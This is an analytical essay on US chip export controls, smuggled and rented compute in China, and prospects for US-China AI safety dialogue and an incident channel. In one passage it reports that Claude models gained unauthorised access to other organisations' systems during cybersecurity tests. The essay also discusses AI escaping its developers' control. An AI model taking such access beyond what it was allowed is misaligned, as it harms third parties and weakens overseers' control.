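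American controls contribute a lot to that constraint. Without the newest chipmaking machines, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, remains at the 7-nanometre process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Memory is another bottleneck. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million AI chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked the high-bandwidth memory that Washington restricted in December 2024. Huawei had also illicitly obtained nearly three million dies from Taiwan's TSMC in 2023 and 2024, so its 2025 output may overstate what China can make for itself.

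Restrictions on chips thus bring Huawei customers, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment keep it from supplying them all. This is why Chinese self-sufficiency can rise while chips remain in short supply. The shortage also makes a 41% market share a smaller achievement than it sounds.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have more American hardware than the export rules alone would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI used two methods. Adding up alleged diversions and scaling them up for undetected cases gave about 530,000, and multiplying the number of dealers in China by their likely sales gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring,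 although both methods rely on some of the same press investigations.

China also rents from data centres abroad, which supply a quarter of its AI compute, according to Institute for Progress research cited in *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). The same commentary criticises the November 2026 rule for requiring a licence for the hardware but not for renting it.

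Export controls raise the price of restricted chips even when smugglers evade them. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would not pay that much for something they could easily get elsewhere. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) therefore goes too far in taking Tencent's use of restricted chips as evidence that hardware controls are futile.

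The licence applications also suggest a shortage. Companies applied to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Applicants may well ask for more than they expect to get, but McGuire calculated that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028. The approval records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they prove little about supply.

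### From chips to models

The gap in models is much narrower than the gap in chips. In May 2025 RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American capabilities that year. A year later, DeepSeek's reported estimate of a 12-to-18-month gap suggests this was too optimistic, at least for DeepSeek. That estimate is one company's judgement of itself, but other Chinese experts are no more optimistic. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that at a summit hosted by Tsinghua in January 2026, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%, mainly because of the gap in compute.

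Chinese state media prefer to talk about model size. Chen and Gu (2026) report in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* that Kimi K3, released in 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the largest open model in the world. However, total size is a weak guide to computing power because many large models use only a small part of their weights for each piece of text.

The effect of the controls should be judged by comparing a Chinese model with the one the same engineers would have built with more chips, which nobody can observe. Many commentators instead treat a strong Chinese model as proof that the controls have failed. Strong Chinese models also depend partly on American hardware. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI, so their success depends on older purchases, legal but weaker chips, smuggling and rental. Building one good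 model also takes far less compute than running it for hundreds of millions of people. RAND made this point when it predicted parity, saying that China could match the United States on test scores while the United States kept a large advantage in what it could do with its models.

Supporters of the controls make the reverse mistake when they cite the compute gap as proof that the controls work. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* calls chip controls "a means to an end", and the end is a lead in AI. The American lead so far is perhaps a year or so, and no one knows how much of it the controls produced. American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. McGuire attributes this mainly to China's lack of chips, whereas DeepSeek's founder reportedly listed lower Chinese investment as a separate cause. Both views are plausible, and the figures don't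 show which is right. The controls' military aim is even harder to assess, because an army may need far fewer chips than a company training the largest models.

The controls hurt Chinese developers most now, while Huawei is short of machines and memory. They will hurt the United States more later if Chinese suppliers mature and Washington has no sales left to withhold. People who expect decisive advances in AI within the next few years therefore have good reason to value a year's delay highly, while those who expect a contest lasting decades have more reason to worry about the customers Nvidia has lost to Huawei.

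## Whether rivals can cooperate on AI safety

In his March 2024 interview with CGTN, Liang made three arguments for cooperation that don't depend on which country is ahead: advanced AI may become uncontrollable, Cold War rivals agreed on nuclear arms control, and AI, like climate change, is a problem nobody can solve without China. He spent only a sentence or two on each. The first is the strongest, and the comparisons with arms control and climate change need a good deal of qualification.

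### A danger to both sides

As large models grow, they gain some abilities that developers did not specifically program, and researchers cannot yet explain how. Liang calls the resulting danger an "uncontrollable risk". It gives the two rivals a common interest, because a system that escaped its developer's control in either country could hurt people in both. By contrast, if the danger is a Chinese army with better AI, Washington gains by keeping chips from China.

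His comparison with keeping a monkey in a zoo is less convincing. Zookeepers can contain monkeys because people are smarter than monkeys, but the AI that worries him might be smarter than people.

Events since 2024 have made the worry look more reasonable. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the American developer Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents fall far short of an AI acting against humanity.

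People can also trust a model that is wrong. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN story that American intelligence analysts used a chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified some of the cargo as nuclear weapons parts for Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, the two countries came close to a military clash because of a chatbot's error.

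### The nuclear comparison

Liang pointed to the Cold War agreements and asked, "Why can't we do the same with possible threats of AI?" One reason is that Washington and Moscow limited things they could count. Their first agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, and satellites could photograph silos and submarines. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

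An AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, so only the chips and data centres can be counted, and even those are hard to count. The top of Epoch AI's estimated range for chips smuggled into China is more than five times the bottom, which is far too imprecise for an inspector. A count also doesn't show what the chips are being used for, since a data centre used to train a dangerous model can look much like one used to answer customers' questions. Export controls may make counting harder in the long run, because the more China relies on chips from its own factories, the less foreigners will know about how many it has.

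Inspection is another difficulty, because an inspector with full access to a model's weights could copy the model. The American and Soviet inspectors who visited each other's missile sites after 1987 could count missiles without learning how to build them. Governments might prevent copying by letting outsiders test a model under supervision without handing over the weights, but this would show little beyond how the model behaves in the tests. The leading American developers are also private companies, so Washington would have to bind them before it could promise Beijing anything about their models.

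The Cold War rivals also understood that they were vulnerable to each other. Either could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so extra missiles added little safety. AI offers no such balance. Chen reports President Trump's statement that whoever wins the AI race "wins", and a government that believes this has a strong reason to keep going. Liang's uncontrollable risk could create a different kind of mutual vulnerability, in which each country is exposed to its own systems as well as its rival's, but it would restrain them only if both governments believed in it. Nobody in the Cold War doubted what a hydrogen bomb would do. Trump, however, has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has taken a more measured tone, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a Manila Times report.

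The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer but discouraging precedent. Laboratories, like data centres, are hard to tell apart by purpose, and the treaty had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its weapons programme. Arms control shows that enemies can bargain over a shared danger, and Liang claimed no more than that. But it gives less reason to expect a binding limit on AI until someone works out how to check compliance.

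### The climate comparison

China emits roughly a third of the world's carbon dioxide, so other countries cannot stop global warming unless China cuts its emissions. Liang says the same about AI: "You can't solve this problem without China."

AI fits the claim better than climate does in one respect. Warming depends on total emissions, and one careless country adds only its share. But a single developer that loses control of a powerful AI system might cause a disaster alone, so an agreement has a serious gap if it leaves out China or any other country able to build such systems.

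But most of the compute and the most capable models are in the United States, so Washington could reduce much of the present danger by regulating its own companies, whatever Beijing does. This weakens Liang's claim for now, but it gets stronger as Chinese developers catch up.

The incentives for climate and AI also differ. Delaying emissions cuts saves a country money at other countries' expense, whereas a country that delays building AI may fear losing its place to a rival, so it wants assurance that the rival is delaying too. Climate diplomats can at least check national emissions against energy statistics and satellite readings, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how close a model is to escaping control.

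### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, two months after Liang's interview, but issued no joint statement. The Chinese government said its delegation protested at the talks against American restrictions on China's AI industry.

No second round of talks followed for two years, though President Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

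AI next came up in September, during trade consultations, where the two teams had candid and constructive exchanges, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The two announcements, as given in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that Washington's uses the term "super intelligence". Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

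The US set fairly high expectations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This was the main result he reported after the leaders met on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and twice as covering only "major" actions or operations. A drone that picks its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version but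 might comply with the second.

The Chinese account is vaguer still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but the article mentions no military agreement. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that, nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Neither Bessent's reported remarks nor Xinhua's article mentions an exchange of testing methods or an alert channel in operation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

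### Talks under export controls

Chip controls seem to have been off the agenda in 2026. Huxiu's commentary reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, explicitly said they were not part of the September talks. The commentary is a weak source for such an important point, but nothing reported from Shenzhen contradicts it. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence.

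The controls stayed in force throughout, and Washington often tightened them around the same time as it talked.

| Date | Talks | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Biden and Xi agree in California to hold AI talks | Washington had widened the controls a month earlier |
| May 2024 | First dialogue, in Geneva | The 2023 limits remain |
| Late 2024 | Leaders agree on human control of nuclear weapons | A new package follows about two weeks later |
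| May 2026 | Leaders agree in Beijing to resume talks | China may buy the H200 under licence, but nothing faster |
| November 2026 | Leaders meet in Shenzhen | Washington had issued new limits on data centres abroad three days earlier |

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Washington also put Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies on its export blacklist, according to a headline in Caixin (2026).

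This record and Liang's own Cold War example are both hard to reconcile with his claim that exclusion destroys the trust that agreement needs. From around 1950 until 1994, the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through a joint system of controls known as CoCom, and all the major arms control treaties of the Cold War date from those years. Beijing's recent conduct fits the same pattern. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, a journalist asked the foreign ministry about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, repeated China's objection to closed "small circles" and said that the two sides were in touch about the summit, which went ahead.

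Still, the separation is not secure. China has suspended talks with Washington in both fields Liang offers as models. It suspended climate talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024, over American arms sales to the island. Neither suspension was about chips, but they show that Beijing will give up talks on a shared danger to protest about something else. The controls may also have made the AI talks shallower, though no one could tell that from the dates alone. The two-year gap is poor evidence for it, because similar controls were already in place when the officials met in Geneva, and the change of American president is at least as good an explanation.

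Some of Liang's colleagues at Tsinghua assume the rivalry will continue. Xiao Qian, another vice dean of I-AIIG, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Sun Chenghao, of the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, separates chips and export controls from shared risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). He says an arrangement for the shared risks would need, among other things, a responsible department on each side and clear rules about which incidents require notice. Liang told CGTN that the Western attitude behind exclusion "should be abandoned". He didn't say that this had to happen before any agreement, but his argument gives much less guidance than Xiao's or Sun's if the attitude persists.

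Neither the China Daily article nor Chen's article in the Global Times quotes Liang. In Chen's article, Xin Qiang, a scholar of the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, warns that American rivalry could fragment AI governance, which sounds like something Liang would say.

### Whether an American lead makes safety easier

Many Americans who worry about AI safety also want to keep China behind. Chen reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slower AI development but said democracies should not slow down so much that American companies lose their lead over China. On this view, chip controls help safety by giving American developers more time. Developers who are a year ahead can spend some of that year on testing and still be first, but almost any delay would erase a one-month lead.

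Extra time improves safety only if somebody uses it for safety work. Xin argues that fear of China instead pushes safety aside, because American politicians worry that tighter rules would let China catch up. Some evidence supports this. Trump told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety. Politicians can object to tighter rules on these grounds however large the American lead is.

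A lead may also help a country be cautious at home while making agreement abroad harder. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries did not agree to limit strategic weapons until 1972, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. A country that is behind has reason to suspect that any limit will keep it there, and Xin raises this objection when he says governance should not lock in existing advantages. Amodei's argument therefore works better as advice to American companies than as a plan for a treaty.

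### The incident channel

The Manila Times described the September visit as "marked more by pomp than substance", and a sceptic can also point to questions left open since then. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Huxiu's commentary adds that they had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, or whether one side could set the threshold alone.

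However, the talks can have substance even if they begin modestly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they limited any strategic weapons. Chow reports that former American officials also expect the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for an incident line even though the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

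In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and both knew what such an accident was. The hotline comparison fails here because the United States and China would still have to agree on what an AI incident is. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, therefore puts a shared definition of "major risk" first among its proposals for the dialogue. It also proposes deadlines for reporting and consequences for a government that fails to report.

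Track 2 dialogues, regular meetings of scholars and former officials who do not negotiate for their governments, are a sensible place to draft such definitions. The Brookings Institution and the Tsinghua centre where Sun works have run one on AI since 2019. Participants can try out a threshold without committing anyone to it, though they can't make a government use it.

Even a well-defined channel would carry news of incidents only after they had happened. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods goes some way towards that, but it would not oblige companies to use them.

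Each government also has a reason to keep quiet about a runaway model, because an alert would reveal to its rival what the model could do and how its developer lost control. If former American officials value the talks as a way to learn about Chinese vulnerabilities, Chinese officials are presumably aware of that. The first convincing evidence that the channel works would be a warning from one government about an incident the other could not have discovered on its own.
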